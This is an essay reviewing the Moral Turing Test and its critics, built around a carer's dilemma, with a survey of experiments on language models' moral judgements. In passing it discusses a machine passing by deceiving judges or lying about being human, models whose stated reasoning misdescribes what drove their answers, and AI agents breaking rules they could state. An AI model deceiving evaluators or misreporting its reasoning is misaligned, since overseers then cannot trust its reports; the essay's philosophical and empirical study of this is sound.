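In *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow asks instead what we would owe a machine. A machine passes his test if choosing between its continued existence and a hospital patient's life would be the same kind of dilemma as choosing between two patients.

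### One case in three versions

Suppose Mr Hale, an old man who lives alone, falls in his kitchen. He isn't hurt, and he makes his carer promise not to tell his daughter, who would want him to move into a home. That evening the daughter phones and asks how he is.

In the conversational version of the test, the judge describes this case to two hidden contestants and asks what the carer should do. One contestant would keep quiet this time but nag Mr Hale to tell his daughter himself. The other would keep the promise unless he fell again, and would tell the daughter only to ask her father. The judge can ask further questions, such as whether it would matter if the daughter were a doctor, and then has to say which contestant is the machine. The machine passes if, over many conversations, judges do no better than chance.

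Allen and his colleagues worried that this test rewards skill in giving reasons. A Kantian may welcome that, because Kant held that a good person does the right thing for the right reasons. John Stuart Mill thought an act could be right without a good motive. In his example, a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. Most of us would also call a small child kind for giving her toy to a crying friend, even though she could not explain why that was kind.

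The conversational version may not satisfy the Kantian either, because the judge learns which reasons a contestant gives but not which ones it acts on. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition that it had not used, and a machine could likewise mention the promise to Mr Hale when something else had determined its answer.

Allen and his colleagues therefore considered a version based on conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions by a human and a machine, from which the experimenters have removed every detail that would identify either. The machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. Suppose a human carer and a machine have each looked after someone in Mr Hale's position. One told the daughter that her father was fine, then rang back an hour later and admitted that he had fallen. The other told her to ask her father about his day,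 then talked to him about the fall every evening for two weeks, without once losing patience, until he told her himself.

A judge would probably guess that the patient carer was the machine, and the machine would then fail for behaving too well. Turing's machine could hide its skill at arithmetic by making deliberate mistakes, but a designer who taught a care machine to tell a few lies to seem human would defeat the purpose of a moral test.

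The Comparative Moral Turing Test avoids this problem by asking the judge which of the two agents acted less morally. The machine passes if judges do not pick it more often than they pick the human. Most judges would presumably pick the carer who lied and then broke the promise, so the machine would pass even if every judge could tell it was a machine.

The result depends a good deal on who writes the descriptions. "The carer did not mention the fall" and "the carer hid the fall from his daughter" could describe the same phone call, but "hid" already suggests that the carer did wrong. The comparative version also tests for much less than moral agency. A train door with a working sensor never closes on a passenger, whereas a guard who works the doors by hand occasionally will close them on someone. Judges who compared their records would have no reason to call the door less moral, so it would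 pass, although nobody thinks a door is a moral agent.

### How good is good enough

Allen and his colleagues doubted that matching ordinary human conduct was a high enough standard, since people often behave badly. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, share this doubt. A machine that only equalled us would be as fallible as we are, and for safety's sake we may want machines that are better than we are at doing the right thing. On their reading, the comparative test is meant to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations.

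"Unfailingly" is much stricter than a majority of verdicts. A count of verdicts also doesn't measure how bad each action was. Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of actions and pick the human as less moral in 60 and the machine in 40. The machine would pass by majority, even if the human's 60 were all white lies and lost tempers and one of the machine's 40 was leaving a patient on the floor overnight. The experimenters could instead require the machine to do at least as well as the human in every pair, but then one unusually moral human or one careless judge could make almost any machine fail.

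A higher standard also does not help if the judges' own morals are poor. If judges in a slave-owning town had read that one agent returned a runaway slave to his owner and another hid him, most would have picked the second as less moral. A machine that hid him would therefore have failed the test, even though its morals were better than the judges'.

### Ethicists as the measure

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Anderson, a philosopher, proposed comparing a machine with ethicists instead of ordinary people. Both consider the same dilemmas, and the machine does better the more often its verdicts match the ethicists'. Nobody has to guess which answers came from a machine, so the machine gains nothing by imitating human weaknesses.

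Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe a design that the Andersons published with Chris Armen in 2004, which shows how a machine might arrive at such verdicts. It starts from the utilitarian idea of adding up the pleasure and displeasure an action would cause, where each amount is

intensity × duration × probability.

It then applies the same formula to seven duties listed by the British philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Ross called these "prima facie" duties because each holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The machine adds up the values for the duties the action affects. The design weighs the duties against one another using John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

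Suppose the carer is considering whether to tell Mr Hale's daughter. Breaking the promise counts against fidelity, with an intensity of −2, a duration of 1 and a probability of 1, which multiply to −2. Telling her might prevent a worse fall, which counts towards beneficence, with an intensity of 5, a duration of 3 and a probability of 0.2, which multiply to 3. The total is 1, so the carer should tell her. If the chance of preventing a fall is only 0.1, the total is −0.5 and the carer should keep quiet. The verdict therefore depends on numbers that somebody had to estimate. Comparing the machine with ethicists is one way to check whether the estimates are sensible.

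Ethicists disagree, so no machine can match all their verdicts. If two randomly chosen ethicists gave the same verdict on 80 per cent of dilemmas, a machine that agreed with a randomly chosen ethicist equally often would be about as close to the profession as its own members are. Easy questions can also inflate the score. Allen remarks that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger sitting next to you on the train. If a test had 90 questions like that and ten hard ones, each with two possible answers, a machine that got the easy ones right and guessed at random on the rest would match about 95 per cent of the expected verdicts.

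### Talk and conduct

Thomas and Hussain (2023) object in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that calling an action right or wrong is different from doing something right or wrong. If we tell a machine that Mr X lied and it replies that he acted wrongly, we have tested only whether it can apply moral words. A person could write that it is good to help people in need and never help anyone.

This is a sound objection to the conversational version, and it's close to the one that led Allen and his colleagues to replace that version. Thomas and Hussain also apply it to the version with described actions, because a description of an action is not an action. But in this version the judge evaluates what the machine did earlier, and the machine itself doesn't describe anything or apply any moral words. A court also relies on descriptions of what the accused did, and it still tries him for his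 conduct. The objection would succeed if the experimenters asked the machine what it would do in imaginary cases, because its answer would again be talk.

Talking can also be a form of action. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her heart medicine, a careless answer may kill her, and a false one is a lie or something like it. A machine that produces only text does most of its good and harm in conversation. Even so, what it says about Mr Hale's carer is weak evidence of how it would respond to the woman asking about her medicine.

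A contributor to an online forum made a similar objection, that a psychopath might have no difficulty passing. Someone who knows what kind people say can say it without caring about anyone. If caring and uncaring contestants are equally good at moral conversation, then by Bayes' rule a pass does not change the probability that the contestant cares. The same discussion raised the opposite error, in which a machine fails because it says something honest but unpopular, as when religious judges hold its atheism against it. A machine that is allowed to lie could therefore pass because it is a skilled psychopath, while one that must be honest could fail merely because the judges mistook conventional opinions for morality.

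Whether the psychopath is a counterexample depends on what the test is for. Allen and his colleagues offered the conversational version as a criterion of moral agency, not of goodness. We blame a swindler partly because he knows he is cheating, so a swindler who passed would not obviously show that the test had failed. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are fully responsible, but many people would say they are moral agents, though bad ones. The objection is much more serious if the test is supposed to tell us which machines to trust.

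Conduct is useful evidence of an agent's morality, but it is limited because people can behave well out of self-interest. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer fairly because honesty is good for business. He would probably continue to do so until he had a chance to cheat without losing trade. A useful record would therefore include occasions when the agent could have gained by behaving badly and had no reason to expect that anyone would find out. This matters for machines too, since some AI agents have broken rules that they could state.

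Gerdes and Øhrstrøm borrow a related distinction from Drew McDermott. Ethical reasoning means working out what one ought to do, which may be complicated but is otherwise like any other reasoning. Ethical decision-making involves a conflict between duty and self-interest, and requires the freedom to choose self-interest. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think a machine could pass a Moral Turing Test with ethical reasoning alone. It would need to represent what it is to choose freely, but would not have to be free itself. Allen is less sure that the conflict is central, because that view assumes a human psychology that machines may not share. A machine without selfish desires would not have to overcome self-interest to keep a promise, though it might still have goals that conflict with the promise.

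### Verification instead of imitation

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in "Against the Moral Turing Test" (2016) that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals, even when judges consider actions instead of conversation. They think a machine could pass such a test by deceiving the judges, or pass even though it reasoned badly or behaved worse than it was capable of behaving.

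A machine in Mr Hale's kitchen could show the last two faults. Suppose it kept his secret only because it was programmed never to mention falls to anyone. It would have acted as a considerate carer might, but it would also have kept quiet if he had been lying unconscious. Or suppose it could have been built to notice weeks earlier that he was becoming unsteady, but its designers were satisfied once it was as observant as a human carer. A judge who compared the two carers' actions that evening would miss both problems.

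Arnold and Scheutz want verification instead. They think designers should build machines whose reasoning is transparent and accountable, so that anyone who examines it can reliably predict how the machine will act. According to *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test*, they also regard autonomy as necessary for morality, which gives them another reason to deny that the test could strictly verify morality.

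Their criticism has less force against the comparative version, since a machine doesn't have to seem human to pass it. But a machine can still pass that version while reasoning badly, as long as it does no worse than a person. Verification is a better way to find the program that never mentions falls, because an engineer who reads the code can see what the program would do if Mr Hale were unconscious, without waiting for that to happen.

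But the engineer can't verify anything without a statement of what the machine should do. She might write that it must not pass on private information unless someone is in serious danger. Somebody then has to decide whether one fall in a kitchen is a serious danger, and people will disagree about that. The test was supposed to avoid such disagreements, and Allen and his colleagues wanted judges because there is no agreed specification of good conduct.

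Language models create a further difficulty because nobody wrote the reasoning an engineer would have to examine. Anthropic's researchers could trace only some of a small model's answers, which is far from enough to predict how a machine will behave in someone's home. Until tracing methods improve, engineers have to rely largely on observing a model's behaviour. They can test it without asking whether it resembles a person's, for instance by varying Mr Hale's case a hundred times and checking that the machine always calls an ambulance when he is unconscious.

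### Cases the designers did not foresee

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm are more sympathetic to the test and consider how to build a machine that could pass it. They start from a 1949 claim by the logician Arthur Prior that we could infer our duty automatically from the facts of our situation and the relevant moral rules, "if complete knowledge of these were ever attainable".

Their machine would use a logic of time and obligation. From any moment, time branches into the different futures that are still possible. Write F(*x*)*p* for "*p* will be the case in *x* days", M for "it is possible that" and O for "it is obligatory that". The designers then have to decide how these are related. A principle associated with Kant is

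OF(*x*)*p* → MF(*x*)*p*,

which means that nobody has a duty to bring about the impossible. A principle named after the logician Jaakko Hintikka is

¬MF(*x*)*p* → O¬F(*x*)*p*,

which means that whatever is impossible is forbidden. Suppose a carer can reach only one of two patients who have fallen. According to the Kantian principle, she has no duty to help both. According to Hintikka's, she has a duty not to help both, which sounds odd, although it can hardly lead her to do anything wrong. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm say it is still an open question which relations of this kind a machine should use.

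Even with the right logic, the machine would not have the complete knowledge that Prior mentioned. It cannot survey every possible future, and Prior thought that the "total consequences" of an act made no sense as an idea, because later events depend on what other free agents choose. Its designers can also never be sure they have given it every relevant rule. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that a formal reasoner might pass the comparative test within a limited setting, but that people will always be able to find cases outside that setting in which it fails.

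Gerdes and Øhrstrøm illustrate this with the film *I, Robot* (2004). A robot comes upon a car accident in a river and saves Detective Spooner instead of a twelve-year-old girl, because it calculates that he is more likely to survive. Spooner is sure that a human would have tried to save the girl. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm side with him and draw on the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup. For Løgstrup, ethics begins with the fact that people's lives are in one another's hands. He thought that we should act wholly for the sake of the person who depends on us, and that someone who helps only out of respect for a moral rule falls short of this.

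The example shows that a calculation can offend some people's moral sense, but not that the calculation was wrong, so it establishes less than Gerdes and Øhrstrøm want. Many people would agree with the robot, and a lifeguard who swam past a man she could save towards a girl she probably couldn't would have to justify herself to his family. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm go on to claim that no formal system can, even in principle, capture human ethics. But they concede that people also get things wrong in situations their upbringing did not prepare them for, and say that this limitation may therefore not disqualify a machine from passing the test.

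They suggest adding components that let a machine learn from experience and from people it trusts, though the machine would then need a way to tell whom to trust. Language models do learn from people, and they can respond to Mr Hale's case even if no designer foresaw it. They may still fail in cases unlike anything in their training, so the practical advice for both kinds of machine is to test them well beyond the situations their designers had in mind.

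### Meaning and conscience

Bernd Carsten Stahl objected in 2004 that if moral statements can be true or false, a moral agent needs information, meaning data that have a meaning for the agent. He argues that computers in their current form process data without capturing the meaning, so they can reflect morality only in the most basic sense. This raises the same dispute as Searle's Chinese Room, and someone who rejects Searle's argument will want a further reason to accept Stahl's.

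In conversation, a judge can at least look for signs that a machine has missed the meaning of the rule about promises. She could tell it that Mr Hale's daughter is a doctor, then that she lives abroad, then that she has a blue car, and see whether it treats the first two facts as possibly relevant and ignores the third. Turing recommended oral examination for much the same purpose. Later versions of the test lose some of this evidence because the judge only reads descriptions of past actions and cannot question the machine.

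Anthony Beavers, in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, worries instead about what the test might do to our idea of morality. If people now speak freely of machines thinking, as Turing predicted, Beavers thinks it is partly because "thinking" now means a kind of computation and has lost its connection with thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. He says his phone may be smart, but he doesn't take that to mean it is wise. He fears that the meaning of "moral" will change in the same way. If a machine is moral because its output satisfies the judges, conscience and intention become just one way of producing that output, and nobody needs them to be moral. Guilt and responsibility would then lose their place in ethics as well, which is why he speaks of nihilism.

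James Moor's classification of machines shows which distinctions a test based only on output would miss. As Gerdes and Øhrstrøm report, some machines merely have moral effects, such as the robot jockeys in Qatar that spare young boys from dangerous camel races. "Implicit" ethical agents have safeguards built in, like a cash machine that blocks a suspicious withdrawal. "Explicit" ethical agents can reason about right and wrong within a limited field. "Full" ethical agents also have consciousness, intentions and free will, so we can hold them responsible. A test based only on output cannot distinguish an explicit agent from a full one, and the train door example shows that the comparative version may pass an implicit one.

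Beavers's argument works against someone who uses the test as a definition, but not against someone who uses it as evidence. A doctor who diagnoses an infection from a fever has not redefined infection as a high temperature. Allen keeps the distinction that Beavers thinks is in danger. He and Wendell Wallach use the term "functional morality" for machines with some capacity for moral reasoning, to acknowledge that this may fall short of full moral agency. Allen also takes seriously the complaint that calling machines "agents" helps people avoid responsibility for them. He hopes the phrase "artificial moral agent" will sound strange enough to put users on their guard, but this is optimistic because strange phrases become familiar with use.

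### Whether a pass could be enough

Einar Duenger Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, argues that the test is a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. As with Turing's own test, a machine that failed could still have the quality being tested. Machines that fail because they are too patient, or because they do the right thing but cannot explain why, therefore don't count against his claim. The psychopath and the objections of Stahl and Beavers are more of a threat to it, since they concern machines that pass.

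Whether passing the test is sufficient for acting morally depends partly on what "acting morally" means, and so on the disagreement between moral theories that Allen and his colleagues had hoped to bypass. For Mill, a psychopath who keeps his promise to Mr Hale has done the right thing. If he keeps his promises as well as he talks about them, he is no counterexample to the claim that whatever passes acts morally. For Kant, keeping the promise has no moral worth in his case, because he does not do it out of duty.

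Antipov (2025), who focuses on medical ethics, claims less for the test. He thinks it can show that a machine is ethically safe but not that it is a moral agent, because thinking and being a moral agent are fundamentally different. Even safety is a lot to infer from a conversation, for the reasons Thomas and Hussain give.

Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn later in 2024 with "Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test", and he answered her the next year in "In Defense of the Moral Turing Test". The two tests differ, so an argument for Turing's test may not carry over to the moral test by analogy. Proudfoot's account of Turing's test relies on an average judge and an unrestricted game, whereas the Moral Turing Test restricts the questions to morality. An average judge's opinion is also harder to accept as the standard for morality than for intelligence, because by that standard the machine that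 hid the runaway in the slave-owning town acted wrongly.

Honesty also matters more in the moral test than in Turing's game, where nobody thinks a machine less intelligent for lying. In the conversational version of the moral test, the machine still has to pass for human. If the judge asks whether it is human, it can tell the truth and fail, or lie, which many people would count against it in a test of morals.

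## What experiments show about language models and moral rules

Researchers have tested language models on moral questions in two main ways. Some studies ask people to rate a model's answers, usually without telling them that a machine wrote any of the answers. Others give the model several versions of one case and check whether its answer changes only when it should. Models get very high ratings, but people may like an answer even if the model has not grasped the rule behind it. Experiments that vary the case are better evidence of whether a model has grasped the rule, and their results are mixed.

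### GPT-4 against philosophy students

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports what was, as far as the researchers knew, the first systematic Moral Turing Test. They used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour. Five were moral wrongs, such as holding a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Students on an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and raters picked the best student answer for each. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first reply every time. They corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and cut phrases such as "In my opinion", which GPT-4 used in almost every answer.

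The team surveyed 299 US adults and analysed the answers of the 286 who passed its attention checks. Participants saw the two explanations of each act side by side. They said which author seemed to rate higher on each of ten qualities, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, or that they had no preference. The team had not told them that a machine was involved, and only seven participants guessed it.

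GPT-4 did significantly better on seven of the ten qualities, with no clear difference on compassion, emotion and bias. Its lead was moderate. If GPT-4 gets a point each time a participant preferred its answer and loses one each time the participant preferred the student's, the highest possible score for each quality is 10. GPT-4 averaged about 3 for intelligence, the score it would get from a participant who chose it in six pairs, the student in three and neither in one. It averaged 2.4 for rationality, but only about 1.2 for virtue and 1.1 for fairness. Its lead was largest on intelligence and rationality, the qualities that polished prose is most likely to suggest.

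The team then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Participants were right about 71 per cent of the time on average, with accuracy ranging from 58 per cent for a case of arson to 82 per cent for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. GPT-4 therefore met the comparative criterion, which requires a machine to seem no less moral than the human, but failed the original one, under which judges must be unable to tell the two apart.

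Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers were too good, as Allen and his colleagues had feared would happen with a moral machine. But when participants explained what differed, they most often mentioned word choice and length, each at 70 per cent. GPT-4 also had no instructions to seem human, and a persona prompt like the one in San Diego might have changed the second result without changing any of the moral judgements. Because participants compared explanations of other people's behaviour, even the first result concerns moral talk and not conduct.

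### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

The first study in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) again compared a language model with ordinary people, and readers rated the model's explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. The second study set a harder standard than a few sentences from a first-year student. It compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a weekly column in the *New York Times* magazine. The news site The Decoder reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

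The ratings do not show that the model knows more about ethics than an ethicist, though Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the view that language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", on the ground that no person can learn from as many books or social experiences. The raters were not ethicists, and the paper's title refers only to *perceived* expertise. A columnist also writes to interest people who do not share the letter-writer's problem, and may take a less comfortable line than someone whose only aim is to help. Readers who prefer the model's advice may be right, but their preference alone does not show whether the advice is better or merely more agreeable.

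### What a rating measures

The two answers about the robbery at gunpoint show how hard it is to interpret a preference. The student wrote that the man "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemned him, so a reader who prefers one answer cannot be reacting to the verdict. She would give GPT-4's answer the same rating whether she preferred it because the description never says that the victim worked hard, which would be a good reason, or simply because "personal autonomy" sounds educated.

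Length could matter too. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', even though the team had asked GPT-4 to be brief. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the perceived superiority to style.

Researchers could test this by rewriting the students' points in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's points in the students' plainer style. If readers still favoured GPT-4's points, style could not be the whole explanation. Style and content can't be perfectly separated, as Aharoni and colleagues point out, because people also use word choice to work out what a writer means. For example, changing "assaulted" to "hit" also slightly changes the accusation.

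A newer experiment suggests that readers' agreement also depends on who they think the author is. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Both models were years out of date by the time the paper appeared. Another 153 people read the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64 per cent of the time for the older model and 71 per cent for the newer one.

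In the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, readers agreed more with the newer model's answers than with other people's. In scenarios with no moral stakes, they agreed more with people's answers. But when Garcia and colleagues sorted the answers by who readers believed had written them, they found that in every kind of scenario, readers agreed more with the answers they believed were human.

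Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But readers formed their own beliefs about who wrote each answer, so their disagreement may have influenced those beliefs. Someone who found an answer cold and disagreed with it may have concluded that a machine wrote it. Labelling the same answers "human" or "machine" at random would show how much of the effect is prejudice. The experiment also gives some evidence against the simplest explanation from style, that the same features affected both readers' guesses about the author and their agreement. Length, typing errors and words like "I" predicted the guesses but did not themselves predict agreement.

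A model that gets high ratings from many people probably avoids gross moral mistakes, because most readers would notice if it recommended cruelty or ignored half of a dilemma. But each rating applies to only one answer to one case. Someone who has grasped a rule can apply it to other cases, including ones where the usual answer is wrong, and readers never see how the author would have answered those.

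### Matching people's verdicts

Many researchers compare a model's moral verdicts directly with people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise the field for relying mainly on such comparisons. The comparisons can mislead even as a measure of agreement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models, one of them GPT-4o, predicted how 940 people had rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad ones as worse.

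A correlation can be high despite errors like these because it measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose people rate three actions 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale and a model rates them 1, 4 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model rates the first action as worse than people do and the third as better.

Closer agreement with people's verdicts would still not show that a model understands moral rules. Its training text contains many people's opinions about lying, stealing and cruelty, so the model could predict the usual verdict on a familiar case without using the reason for it. To find out whether it uses the reason, researchers have to change the details of the case.

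### One rule in four cases

One moral rule is that you should return what you have borrowed when the owner asks for it. Nadia has borrowed Tom's car. We ask a model four questions about what she should do.

In the ordinary case, Tom asks for his car back on Friday evening, and Nadia would like to keep it for the weekend. She should return it. In the reworded case, we change the names and ask whether it would be all right for the borrower to keep the car until Monday. The situation is the same, but the correct answer is now "no". In the exception, Tom arrives from a pub, obviously drunk, and wants to drive home. Nadia should keep the keys for the night. In the decoy, which resembles the exception, Tom arrives from the same pub, but he has been working behind the bar and has drunk only water. She should return the car.

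| Ordinary case | Reworded case | Tom is drunk | Tom is sober but comes from the pub | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Return | Keep | Return | The model grasps the rule and this exception |
| Return | Return | Return | Return | It applies the words of the rule to every case |
| Return | Return | Keep | Keep | It associates pubs with the exception and misses the reason |
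| Return | Keep | Either | Either | Its answer depends on how we phrase the question |

People who rated only the answers to the ordinary case couldn't tell which of these four models has grasped the rule. All four tell Nadia to return the car, and the one that reacts to the word "pub" might explain why more eloquently than the one that has grasped the rule.

Testing one rule is not enough, because a model that guesses will answer all four questions correctly one time in 16. With ten rules, it would get all four right for fewer than one rule on average. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because someone who understands every rule but gets one question in 20 wrong through carelessness will get all four right for only about eight rules out of ten (0.95⁴ is 0.81).

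The exception should also be unfamiliar to the model. Our example is a version of one in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates asks whether you should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad since lending them to you. A model trained on Plato and two thousand years of commentary may reproduce that exception from its training data without being able to find another.

### Answers that change with the wording

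Some models have failed tests like our reworded case when the changes were very small. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that labelling two options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" could change models' answers. They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models do not stand, because the way researchers had presented the options distorted the results.

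Suppose a model has no view about a dilemma but picks the first option listed 80 per cent of the time. If the experimenter always lists "swerve" first, the model will seem to favour swerving by four to one. Listing "swerve" second would reduce its share to 20 per cent, and averaging the results from both orders would give 50 per cent, correctly showing no preference.

Cheung and colleagues also studied how models' moral answers shift with wording, in a 2025 PNAS paper, "Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making". The biases are "amplified" compared with those of people, whose moral answers also depend on wording. We do not usually say that someone has no grasp of fairness because a pollster's phrasing misled her once. Frequent reversals are more serious, particularly if she cannot see that the two questions were the same.

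A badly presented test can also hide a model's ability. In an unreviewed post about its own small test, RIET Lab reports that twelve leading models scored low when they had to apply a moral principle step by step. Its follow-up experiments suggested that the required output format and the framing of the task accounted for much of the failure. A model may reason correctly but lose marks for laying out its steps in the wrong form. Researchers therefore need to vary the presentation before they conclude that a model holds a moral view or that it cannot reason.

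### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The most encouraging evidence comes from experiments on whether a rule's purpose affects models' judgements. In 2024 Almeida and colleagues repeated several studies of this kind with language models and found that the models' judgements correlated very highly with people's. But the cases were already on the internet, so the models might have been reproducing people's published reactions.

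To exclude this, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) wrote new cases for *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. The paper's latest version, from August 2026, covers 13 models. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A customer who brings a noisy dog violates both the rule's wording and its purpose. A blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, and a customer with a squawking parrot violates only the purpose. A customer who comes for lunch with a friend violates neither. Another rule is Hart's ban on vehicles in the park.

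In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule. Some saw the published cases, and others saw matching new ones that the team wrote after the models' training data ended. The rule's wording and purpose both influenced every model's ratings, in both the new and the published cases.

Nunes and colleagues had expected people to treat the old and new cases alike, but breaking the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old cases and 2.8 in the new ones. All four models' ratings shifted in the same direction. The researchers had not noticed any difference between the sets when they wrote them, so the models cannot have learned the shift from published results. Something in the new cases reduced the effect of the wording on both people's and models' ratings.

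The team then tested whether the results held under changes that should not matter. They gave four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, differently worded instructions, and reversed the scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". These changes affected the ratings, but the rule's wording and purpose still mattered under every combination. The correlation with people's average ratings had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.77. This is much more stable than one would expect from Oh and Demberg's results. The models were newer, and judging whether someone broke a stated rule may also be easier than choosing between two bad outcomes.

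A further experiment tried to separate understanding from imitation. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they must answer within four seconds, and more to its wording when they must wait 15 seconds. The researchers told the models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. The instructions did not change how long the models could compute, so a model that simply applied the rule should have given the same answers under both. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did so. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed their answers as people do, and other models changed theirs in ways that people do not.

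Nunes and colleagues think that a model that behaves like a hurried person without being in a hurry may be reproducing what it has read. On this view, the less human response is the more competent one, so a model can respond more like a person while grasping a rule less well. But the researchers' instructions also described the models as participants in a study, and a model that answered as if it were short of time may only have been playing the part it was given.

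In the last experiment, five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the cases with low, medium or high "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much text a model generates before answering. For most models, the extra effort made no clear difference. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can apply a rule fluently, without working through steps. They also looked at a small sample of the models' reasoning text, which mostly discussed the wording of the rule, even in cases that defeated only its purpose. If the models' judgements depended on purpose but their stated reasoning rarely mentioned it, reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show which considerations affected its answer.

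These experiments have two limits as evidence about morality. The first is that every case stated the purpose of its rule, so the models had to use the purpose but did not have to work it out. People outside a laboratory seldom get such help. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that tests of moral competence often highlight the morally important features of a case in advance.

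In these experiments, researchers also asked only whether someone *broke* a rule. A person can reasonably say that the blind man broke the restaurant's rule and that the waiter should still show him to a table. To test whether a model recognises an exception, researchers would also have to ask what the waiter should do.

### Defining a concept and using it

Other experiments found that models can state a rule correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme clearly, but when it had to write in it, it produced words that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no. The paper calls this "potemkin" understanding, after the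 sham Potemkin villages.

A teacher who heard that explanation from a pupil would assume the pupil understood the scheme. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that this assumption is usually safe for people because, although there are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, people fall into only a few of them, and do so consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that as the definition and write poems to match, so asking for the definition exposes the mistake.

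They put this more exactly. Let *X* be everything that could count as a use of the concept, such as all possible poems and definitions. An interpretation is a function *f* that gives each *x* in *X* the value 1 if it counts as correct and 0 if it doesn't. Call the right interpretation *f*₀ and the set of interpretations that people actually hold *H*. A small set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every *f* in *H*,

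*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*₀.

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept answers every keystone question correctly. A good exam consists of such questions. But the guarantee covers only interpretations in *H*, so if models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about other cases. An exam designed for people is therefore valid for a model only if the model's misunderstandings resemble people's.

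Kripke's quus is an interpretation outside *H*. Teachers do not test for it because no pupil has ever added normally up to 56 and then answered 5. They know this from long experience with pupils, but we have much less experience with language models.

To see how common the problem is, the team tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still made mistakes 40 per cent of the time when producing an example, 40 per cent of the time when editing one, and a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example. The paper gives this last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 corresponds to guessing.

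The researchers also asked the models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then to judge their own answer in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, so its errors did not come merely from consistently applying a slightly wrong idea of the concept. OpenAI's o3-mini, however, contradicted itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, so it is risky to generalise from GPT-4o to later models.

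The lack of a human comparison group weakens the experiment's main claim. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood these concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this only with selected examples. Many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) would still misclassify some of the online advice forum posts in the test. Without a human error rate, we do not know how much of the 40 per cent is peculiar to machines.

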